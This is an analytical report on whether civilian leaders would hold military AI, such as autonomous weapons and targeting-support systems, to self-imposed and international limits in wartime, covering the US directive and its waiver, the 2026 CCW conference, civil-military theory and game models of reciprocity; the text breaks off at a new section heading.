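# Whether civilian leaders would hold military AI to its red lines in wartime

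## Which limits exist and who can lift them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, guide weapons, sort intelligence or advise commanders. Governments have set some limits on it through directives, political declarations and treaty talks, but officials drew up most of these limits when they were not fighting a major war. In such a war, the enemy may ignore similar limits, and a weapon that seemed unnecessary in peacetime may look like the way to avoid losing.

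Whether a limit then holds depends heavily on civilian leaders, meaning the political heads of government and defence and the legislators who oversee them. In a one-party state such as China, the party leadership fills this role. Two questions need separate evidence: whether civilian leaders can make the military obey a limit, and whether they will want to when the war is going badly. A president whose generals obey every order can still order them to drop a limit. A prime minister who wants a limit kept may learn months late that units at the front have switched off a safeguard.

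In this report, a red line is a limit on building or using a weapon that its author has promised not to cross. International limits are those that states agree with each other, in binding treaties or in declarations without legal force. Self-imposed limits are those that a state sets for itself by law, directive or public statement. Supplier's limits are those that companies place on how governments may use their products, such as the limits that the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over in early 2026. A use limit governs how forces may use a weapon, while a development limit governs researching, testing, building or keeping it. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, underlies all of these limits and governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the technology.

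### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The Israeli-made Harpy is an example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects emissions from an air-defence radar, then dives into the radar. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

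A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. The American military's Maven Smart System does this with imagery and other sensor data. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) describes American planners using Maven to choose targets in Iran. The dispatch, in which the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) relays Western press reports, is a weak source for the details, but Maven's general purpose is well known.

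Both kinds of system raise the worry that humans exercise too little judgment over individual strikes. Nobody approves each strike the Harpy makes, and although a person approves those Maven proposes, an officer who has only seconds to review each proposal on a long list may add little to the machine's choice. Most of the limits below concern systems like the Harpy and barely apply to systems like Maven.

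### The American directive and its waiver

The most detailed public limit that any state has set for itself is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

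This rule does not ban any class of weapon or require a human to approve each strike, and the directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise an appropriate level of judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and any system that is not itself a weapon, so it largely does not cover targeting software that is separate from a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, favours treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring much of this software under the rules.

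The directive sets a stronger constraint through its procedure, which it calls the senior review. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the weapon reaches the forces, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The vice chairman is a serving officer and the others are civilian political appointees. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended (or stop, or request new input), and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets requires another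 review.

Several categories of weapon need no senior review, including all semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt, as long as a human supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles, not at people. One example is the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a warship.

"In cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its criteria at the request of the vice chairman or any of the under secretaries who take part in the review. On paper, the waiver leaves in force the general rule on human judgment, the testing requirements and the legal review that each military service must carry out. Without the senior review, however, the service that wants the weapon would itself judge whether the design leaves enough room for human judgment.

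Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". The clause's wording supports that criticism, because it doesn't define urgent military need, set an expiry date or require that the public be informed. In a long war, urgent need is almost permanent. The waiver does, however, force a named civilian to take responsibility for a decision that might otherwise happen by neglect. Legislators have drafted a further check, summarised in the policy database AGORA, that would require the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. The committees would receive this notice after the decision, and part of it could be classified.

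It is hard to establish how often officials have used these procedures. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the department had waived the review for those that did. The difference matters, but we can't tell from the spokesperson's statement which explanation is right.

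The directive binds the department's staff, but because it is an internal order and not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version as deputy secretary, the official who also grants the waivers. The president can order changes too. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. By late September, three weeks after the deadline, the government had published no new version.

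In the memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and holds commanders responsible for lawful use. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace of the Pentagon's plan to revise its autonomous weapons policy. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked the secretary how the department would protect American and allied personnel from unintended harm after such a "compressed" rewrite.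 Meanwhile, a Senate committee has backed its own rules, as Arms Control Today reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Political declarations and national positions

The broadest existing text between states is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched it in February 2023 and settled its final wording that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states pledged to use military AI in keeping with international law, to have senior officials oversee its high-consequence uses, to test it, and to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text does not. The declaration has no legal force and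 no means of checking compliance, so a government can announce that it is leaving or simply stop acting on it.

American allies have adopted their own phrases. *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, lists several. British policy uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. Forty-two states, in a joint statement of September 2025, chose "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer. The wording matters because a person can oversee a system without deciding anything it does, whereas control suggests the power to decide or at least to stop it. None of these phrases comes with a measure of how much human involvement is enough.

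Nuclear weapons are the one area where Washington and Beijing have made a joint commitment. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is a sentence in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, and no public agreement between them since then has made it binding. It does not cover AI in early warning, AI that advises the person deciding, or any conventional weapon. Neither side can inspect the other's compliance, and either leader, or a successor, can drop the commitment without breaking any law.

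In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum-25 and an accompanying framework, which forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework. It also ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, so an equivalent rule may exist out of public view. Congress had also included a similar principle, as a statement of policy, in the defence act of December 2024, which a president cannot repeal alone. These changes are not evidence that American nuclear practice has changed, but they show how quickly a written prohibition can lapse when it rests only on a president's authority.

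China's declared position on autonomous weapons sounds stricter than the American one but may restrain less. In 2018 its diplomats in Geneva favoured banning the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They also proposed defining these weapons narrowly, as ones that, among other features, humans could not stop once started and that could learn to extend their own capabilities beyond what humans expected. Few militaries would want such a weapon. In later papers China has distinguished "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate.

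Russia holds that the existing law of war already governs autonomous technology and that no new treaty is necessary. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, a legal news service, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. A Russian leader who fielded autonomous weapons would therefore be subject only to the general law of war, not to any Russian red line on autonomy itself.

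### The review conference of November 2026

The main attempt to turn such positions into binding law is being made under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

The opponents' strategy was visible before the review conference opened. An expert group finished its report in Geneva in early September. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, written for China's state news agency Xinhua, 谭 (2026) relays the *Washington Post*'s account of the last day. In a closed session, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the text: that systems operate predictably and reliably, that users weigh ethical considerations, and that a human review targets identified by AI before an attack. Each of the two delegations brought about ten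 lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The *Post* noted that several provisions of Directive 3000.09 resemble the deleted passages, so American diplomats were resisting internationally some of what their own government still required at home.

The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, in what Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes as a dispute over observers' rights. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had urged states to agree on binding rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Austria,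 Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

The size of that majority depends on who counts and how. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counts 130 supporters worldwide. The coalition's own *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count for the conference, and Jurist describes those 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or merely being open to one. Even 98 is far more than the dozen or so states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, that the coalition lists as opponents.

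*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), which plainly sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, describes how the wording then changed. By Thursday evening the drafters had bracketed the operative phrases and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, a term that hardly anyone present could explain. During the night the majority gave way step by step, until the proposed protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, both of which Russia reportedly refused. By half past three, states had settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

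The verb matters because negotiating a protocol means working towards a legal text, whereas delegates can elaborate an instrument for years and end up with guidelines. Under the new mandate, the expert group will draft during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The Swiss view has some merit because the group now has a drafting task and a date. But states must still make the final decision by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 just as they did in 2026.

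The American delegation preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Trump's June memorandum gives some of the reasons, which are that AI can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians, and that America's competitors are deploying autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is right, a treaty would restrict only the states that comply. Russia sees no legal gap for a treaty to fill, because the law of war already requires every attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law of war was written without automated targeting decisions in mind. They have a point on the detail, because existing law does not expressly require a human to review a target chosen by a machine. A provision requiring that review was among those struck out in September.

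A binding protocol would also have been harder to leave. A state that withdraws from the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. No other limit in this section restricts withdrawal in this way. But a protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so the objectors could stay out.

### How a red line can fail

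Limits on weapons fail in several ways, and these differ in who acts and in how much outsiders can see.

Open withdrawal is the most visible way to lift a limit. A government announces that it no longer accepts the limit, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have done with the treaty against anti-personnel landmines. If the limit is self-imposed, the government needs only a new directive or memorandum and doesn't have to notify other states. Civilian leaders make this decision, so a withdrawal is a failure of their will to keep the limit and is not evidence about their control over the military.

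A waiver suspends a rule for one case without repealing it. The public may never hear of it, and a long series of waivers can leave a rule with no practical effect even though officials still cite it. Predelegation has a similar result. A political leader gives commanders advance permission to use a weapon without a new order, so they can use it without breaking or suspending a rule, but the civilian leader is no longer part of the decision.

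Officials can change a limit by reinterpreting its words. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The published directive does not contain that phrase, and it provides for weapons that attack without further human input, so the official made the rule sound stricter than it is. Wartime pressure would more likely lead officials to read the rule loosely, and the definitions allow for this. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. Under the present text, a whole model of tank is too broad. A lawyer who stretched that category could exempt a weapon from the senior review without any change to its software. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need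 an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) shows that the meaning of the basic terms is already in dispute.

In a secret violation, the government breaks a limit while affirming it in public. Limits on autonomy are unusually easy to violate this way, because a drone that a pilot steers and a drone that picks its own target can look identical from outside and differ only in their software. Official secrecy makes violations even harder to detect. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The Pentagon may be complying fully, but its silence means that legislators and allies have to take this largely on trust. Leaders may also be deceived if a service hides a violation from its own ministry.

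People can also simply ignore a limit, without announcing a change, granting an exemption or reinterpreting the rule. Directive 3000.09 requires senior commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon beyond its approved category without new approval, but a unit under fire might change the settings anyway. If civilian leaders find out, they may be unable to stop it, which means they have lost control, or they may choose to ignore it, which means they no longer want the limit. In either case, the enemy's conduct can serve as an excuse under reciprocity, the practice of keeping a limit as long as the other side does and answering a violation in kind.

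## What theory says about leaders, soldiers and limits in war

Most of the limits described so far assume that officers will tell a civilian what a weapon does and then obey the civilian's decision. Political scientists have argued for almost seventy years about when officers do this. They wrote mainly about coups, budgets and strategy and rarely discussed limits on weapons, so the predictions about limits below are inferences from their theories. Other theorists treat a limit as a bargain with the enemy that depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing.

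### Obedient soldiers and questioning leaders

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that politicians decide whether to fight and for what purpose, while officers, as trained professionals, decide how to fight and in return stay out of politics. He called this objective control. *Civilian Control of the Military* (Desch, 1999) explains that under its opposite, subjective control, civilians intervene in the military at every level and try to make it resemble civilian society. Huntington thought objective control was more stable.

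In Huntington's theory, professional officers should keep to a limit that political leaders have stated as policy. A flat ban on a weapon is a matter of policy, but a rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to classify. How long a drone may search before it must request new instructions looks like a technical question, which politicians in this theory leave to officers. Officers could then loosen the limit through many small professional decisions without disobeying an order.

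Objective control also does not protect a limit from civilians who want to remove it. Huntington contrasted a military outlook, which favours the discriminate use of force, with an American liberal outlook that alternates between using no force and using as much as possible. If he was right, the pressure to drop a limit in a long war may come from the cabinet rather than the generals. But this is a generalisation about attitudes in one country, and it is weak evidence about any particular government.

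Huntington also argued that officers gain freedom when authority over them is divided, as it is between the president and Congress, because they can play one group of civilians off against another. Giving Congress a say over waivers could therefore weaken a limit as well as protect it, because a service whose request the secretary had refused could turn to sympathetic legislators.

Huntington's student Eliot Cohen rejected the division of labour in *Supreme Command* (2002). He called it the "normal theory" and objected that it gives soldiers "as free a hand as possible in military matters" (quoted in *Fighting Men*, The National Interest). His counterexamples are Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals relentlessly. They asked about tactics and even "particular pieces of hardware", according to the Claremont Review of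 Books. The Hoover Institution describes the result as an "unequal dialogue", in which leaders and officers argue openly over strategy but the civilian has the last word.

A leader like this would probably learn that a unit had relaxed its targeting rules sooner than one who left such matters to the professionals. But by asking the same questions, the leader would also learn how many lives or battles were being lost because of the limit, and a leader used to overruling generals may be just as willing to overrule an earlier policy. Churchill's government, for example, bombed German cities. Following Cohen's advice would therefore strengthen civilian control, but it wouldn't make civilians any more likely to want to keep the limit.

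Cohen's evidence is also selective. He chose four leaders who won, so his cases can't show how often interfering leaders lose. He was studying who wins wars rather than who keeps limits. And no prime minister could question officers about every software update for every drone.

### Watching and punishing

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver applies a model from economics in which a principal (here the civilian) wants a job done and an agent (the officer), who knows more about the job, does it. He doesn't assume that professional pride makes officers obey. The officer can "work", which means doing the task as the civilian wants, or "shirk", which could include using a weapon more freely than ordered and need not involve laziness.

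Whether a commander obeys a limit depends on the chance of getting caught and the likely punishment. Suppose a commander gains 2 by ignoring the limit and loses 10 if punished. Obeying is then the better choice if the chance of being caught and punished is at least 2/10, or 0.2. In a desperate battle, the gain may double to 4 because the forbidden use would save the commander's own troops. The punishment may shrink to 5 because governments are reluctant to dismiss generals who are winning. The chance would then have to be at least 0.8. As in this invented example, a war can weaken a limit even if civilians watch as closely as before.

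Civilian leaders may not punish a general even when the insubordination is clear. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, examine two cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Colin Powell kept his post after obstructing Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

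The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises Feaver's expectation that civilians will monitor less intrusively as monitoring costs rise. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) adds a second disincentive in a formal model of military discipline. A government loses the services of soldiers it catches committing violations, since it can't arrest them and also send them to fight. In the model, a government does no monitoring when monitoring costs are high and enough to deter every violation when they are low. This all-or-nothing result comes from the model's simple payoffs, and real armies fall somewhere in between. But an army short of soldiers still has a reason not to look for violations.

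Feaver used the Cold War as evidence against Huntington. By many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians never adopted objective control, yet the United States prevailed. Desch finds the principal–agent approach more of a framework than a theory. He argues that it should predict constant tension between civilians and officers, when the tension has varied, and that it may not work well outside the United States. The approach is still the most useful of these theories for analyzing a weapons limit because it focuses on who can detect a breach and what happens to the person responsible.

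The principle of civilian control also gives less reason to hope that officers will defend a limit. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver's democratic principle that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". By that principle, a general who kept observing a self-imposed limit after the president had ordered its removal would be shirking. The general could properly refuse an order to break the law of war, but many limits on autonomy are stricter than that law.

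### Whether war weakens civilian control

Theorists have disagreed about whether war loosens civilian control. Harold Lasswell feared that a long military crisis would create a "garrison state", in which power passes to the generals. Stanislaw Andreski thought the opposite, that soldiers are tempted into politics when they have no wars to fight or prepare for.

Desch largely agrees with Andreski, but distinguishes foreign from domestic threats. He measures civilian control by who prevails when civilians and officers want different things. He expects civilians to prevail most reliably when a country faces a serious foreign threat and little danger at home. Such a threat tends to bring experienced leaders to power, unite civilian institutions and turn officers' attention outwards. Control is weakest when the main threat is domestic. When both threats are severe, the outcome is harder to predict,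 and Desch expects serious problems.

If Desch is right, a united country fighting a foreign enemy is unlikely to lose a limit because senior commanders disobey. But he also expects civilian and military opinion to converge under a foreign threat. He judges civilian control by who wins when the two sides disagree, so if ministers and generals both decide that a limit must go, control still counts as firm. His measure helps show whether civilians can control the military, but not whether they want to keep the limit. It also suits large disputes over budgets or the use of force better than the conduct of a drone unit at the front.

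### What software does to the cost of watching

Software can make military units easier to monitor. A weapon can record which targets it proposed, who approved them and how quickly, so that officials could later review thousands of attacks that no civilian witnessed. Officials could also check within seconds whether the installed program matches the approved version by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two. Both checks rely on units keeping honest records and handing them over.

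Understanding the program takes much more work. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that nobody could fully understand how the system's software components would interact, or test them in realistic conditions before a war. He added that military software became reliable only because people changed it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

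Parnas was worried about the reliability of a research project, but his point about repairs in the field also matters for civilian control. A civilian who approves a weapon in peacetime approves one version of its software. If engineers then change it every few weeks to defeat new jamming, the civilian must either review each change, which slows the repairs that keep the weapon working, or trust the engineers.

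Software may also change who knows more. Feaver's model assumes that officers know more than their civilian masters, but an officer using a system trained on data may not know why it chose a target. The supplier's engineers may know more than both the officer and the civilians. A minister then depends on a general for information, the general depends on a contractor, and a breach can begin at any level without the people above noticing.

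### Control in one-party states

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping commands them as chairman of its Central Military Commission, and political commissars and party committees work alongside the commanders. The Soviet Union also put political officers in its units. Both systems are much closer to subjective than to objective control. Yet Desch counts the Cold War militaries of both the Soviet Union and the United States as models of subordination to civilian authority, so an army can evidently be political and still obey.

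Feaver's reasoning would attribute that obedience to close monitoring and severe punishment. But a commissar whose main task is to detect disloyalty may know little about a drone's targeting settings, and officers who fear punishment have a strong reason to hide mistakes. The leaders themselves face few checks, and without an independent press or a legislative opposition, they can secretly drop a limit with less risk of exposure at home.

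Party leaders can impose a limit on an unwilling military when they want one. In the 1980s the Soviet armed forces resisted foreign inspections under the planned treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the political leaders overruled them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) draws on memoirs and Politburo accounts to explain why. The leaders had concluded that the military was mainly protecting its own bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass it without changing the balance of power. They made this decision in peacetime, about a limit they favoured, so it is weak evidence of whether they would have kept to that limit while losing a war.

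### A limit as a bargain with the enemy

Reciprocity can keep two enemies within a limit even if both would gain from cheating, as long as each expects to suffer later for breaking it. A simple repeated game with invented payoffs shows how strong that expectation must be.

We can model a war as a series of rounds, each lasting perhaps a month. In each round, both sides choose at the same time whether to keep the limit or violate it. Each side gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 if both violate it. If only one side violates it, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a side does better by violating the limit, whatever the enemy does. But each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. The enemy detects a violation with probability *d*, and once it does, both sides violate the limit for the rest of the war.

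If both sides keep the limit, each can expect a total of

3 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.8² × 3) + … = 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15.

Once restraint has collapsed, the rest of the war is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 to each side.

Now suppose that one side violates the limit once and then returns to restraint. It gets 5 immediately. If there is another round, the rest of the war is worth 5 to it if the enemy detected the violation and 15 if not. Its expected total is

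5 + 0.8 × [5*d* + 15(1 − *d*)] = 17 − 8*d*.

Restraint does at least as well as violating when 15 ≥ 17 − 8*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.25. The threshold is the same for a side that plans to violate in every round until the enemy notices.

If the probability of another round falls to 0.6, continued restraint is worth 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 and collapse is worth 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. A single violation is then worth

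5 + 0.6 × [2.5*d* + 7.5(1 − *d*)] = 9.5 − 3*d*.

Now *d* must be at least 2/3. With these payoffs, the general condition is *d* ≥ (1 − *w*) / *w*, where *w* is the probability of another round.

| Probability of another round | Average length of the war in rounds | Lowest detection probability that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
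| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |

If the chance of another round is below 0.5, even certain detection can't make restraint worthwhile. Leaders who expect the war to end soon have little future cooperation to lose, and those who think the forbidden weapon would itself end the war have even less. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a violation brings a larger gain. If an unanswered violation is worth 7 instead of 5, the probability of detection needed to sustain restraint doubles to 0.5 when the chance of another round is 0.8. When that chance is 0.6, no level of detection is enough.

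Violations of limits on autonomy are hard to detect because they may show only in a drone's software. The enemy might recover that software from a wreck or learn of it from a defector, but perhaps only months later. Bans on weapons such as poison gas, which leave distinctive traces, are much easier to sustain.

### What the game leaves out

The game allows for missed violations but not for false alarms. Suppose that in 5 per cent of rounds one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, and restraint ends. Each side then has less to lose by cheating, so the detection threshold at 0.8 rises from 0.25 to 0.35. If the war lasts long enough, restraint will also collapse even if nobody cheats. Permanent punishment makes such mistakes very damaging, and real governments might prefer a limited reprisal followed by a return to the limit.

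The game also treats each country as a single decision-maker. In one of Morrow's models, soldiers from the two armies meet in pairs and each decides whether to honour the rules. Some who would prefer mutual restraint violate the rules anyway, because they expect the other side to do so and fear being the victim. If this fear is strong enough, everyone violates the rules. Leaders could therefore reach a bargain they both want to keep, only for their soldiers to break it because they expect the other side to. The game also leaves out the culture of each military, which Jeffrey Legro uses to explain wartime restraint.

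The payoffs stay the same in every round, whereas in a real war they change with the fighting. Morrow also models war as a series of battles that move the two sides towards victory or defeat. In that model, violations become more attractive to a side as it gets closer to winning, because the next battle is worth more to it. This contradicts the common view that desperate states are the ones that break rules. But a losing side in the model can quit at any time and lose only the stakes, which a government can't do if it expects the enemy to massacre its people. Morrow's data on reciprocity in past wars are a separate test.

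### Inspection and secrecy

Enemies seldom let each other's inspectors in, even though detection is so important, and Coe and Vaynman explain why. In their model, one state may arm secretly, and a rival decides whether to accept a deal or respond with war or an arms build-up. A deal is possible only if inspection reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack or to gain an advantage in an arms race. If deterring cheating requires a 0.67 probability of detection and the most thorough inspection that the inspected state can safely allow achieves only 0.4, no deal is possible, even though both states would benefit from one. Coe and Vaynman get the same main results in an extension where both sides may arm.

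In the model, states can always reach a deal if this conflict between transparency and security is absent, however tempting it is to cheat. Mistrust alone therefore can't explain why states fail to agree, because enough inspection would overcome it. Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the programmes could learn how to overthrow him. Iraq had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it no longer had the weapons, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

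Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because spies and reporters could see them being built. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only intrusive inspection would have shown whether they had. British ministers refused inspections partly to hide how few military supplies Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

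Software, like aircraft production, is harder to inspect than battleships, and in some respects it is the hardest of the three. To verify that a drone cannot choose its own targets, an inspector might need to study its code, which could reveal how the drone recognises a target and so how to deceive it. The inspector would also have to know that nobody would install different code the next day. Many of the components also have civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) discusses the problem this creates for arms control in general terms.

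Negotiators have sometimes found a way around the problem. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the missile treaty, but American officials eventually decided these were too intrusive to accept themselves. A later proposal gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. An equivalent for autonomous weapons would have to confirm that a person had approved each target without showing how the software found it.

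Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is common and important, but it may not explain every failure. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make an agreement possible. The theory is also about building weapons, mostly in peacetime. Two states at war are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors, so each must rely on what its own intelligence can detect.

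### Supreme emergency

The philosopher Michael Walzer asks when leaders would be morally justified in breaking a limit. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that armies may never deliberately attack civilians except in a rare "supreme emergency", a phrase of Churchill's. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) sets out the two conditions for this exception. The danger must be imminent, leaving leaders no other means of averting it. It must also be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as large-scale massacre rather than ordinary defeat.

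Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities, which he thinks the Nazi threat justified from 1940 until 1942, by which time the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the war and Germany had begun to suffer setbacks. He thinks leaders in such an emergency do what they must but are still guilty of a wrong, and he approves of Britain's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war.

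Bellamy objects that the exception contradicts Walzer's own theory, which rests on individual rights, and weakens the most important restraint on war. He also disputes the history. Britain did not stand alone in 1940, because Commonwealth countries were fighting with it, and bombing cities was not its only option, as Walzer concedes in calling the case a thought experiment. Bellamy also claims that killing civilians is never a military necessity, since better alternatives always exist. This is his hardest objection to establish, because it would have to be true in every future war. His own solution keeps the rule against deliberately attacking civilians but gives them less protection, because it lets leaders in an emergency accept more civilian deaths as a side effect of attacks on military targets.

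Brian Orend, another critic, thinks breaking the rule in such an emergency is wrong but excusable, because leaders under mortal threat act on something like animal instinct. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments make these decisions in committees, with time to weigh the alternatives, as Churchill's government did. This seems right, and it matters for predicting what leaders will do as well as for blaming them. If leaders deliberate, advisers, lawyers and procedures have a chance to influence them.

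Other critics focus on who decides that an emergency exists. C. A. J. Coady calls the idea "too elastic" (quoted in Dissent) and asks why states should have an exemption that Walzer denies to other groups. Stephen Nathanson, as summarised by Primoratz, points out that many Americans would have called the situation after the 11 September 2001 attacks a supreme emergency, although it fell far short of Walzer's standard. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the enemy could invoke the exception too. If it could, both sides might feel entitled to abandon the same limit.

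Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the exception as narrow and consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought. Primoratz tries to narrow it further, to cases where a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land, and excludes the mere loss of a state's independence. Most wars would not qualify under either version if an impartial judge applied it. In practice, the leaders who want to break the rule decide whether the exception applies, so Nathanson's objection matters most for predicting what they will do. Even in Walzer's own example, Britain kept bombing cities almost until the end of the war, long after the emergency had passed.

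Most limits on military AI are easier to justify overriding than the ban on attacking civilians, because breaking them does not necessarily wrong anyone. A government that skipped a review of an autonomous weapon to prevent a massacre would have a much stronger case than one that bombed a city for the same reason. But the American waiver's standard, urgent military need, is far lower than Walzer's, because such need can arise in a war the country is winning and when other weapons are available.

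## Comparisons across many wars and weapons

The repeated game in the previous section used invented payoffs, so it can't show how often states at war keep to their limits. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing what states did in many past wars. Almost all of this evidence concerns the law of war and older weapons, because limits on military AI are too new to have a record.

### How Morrow measured compliance

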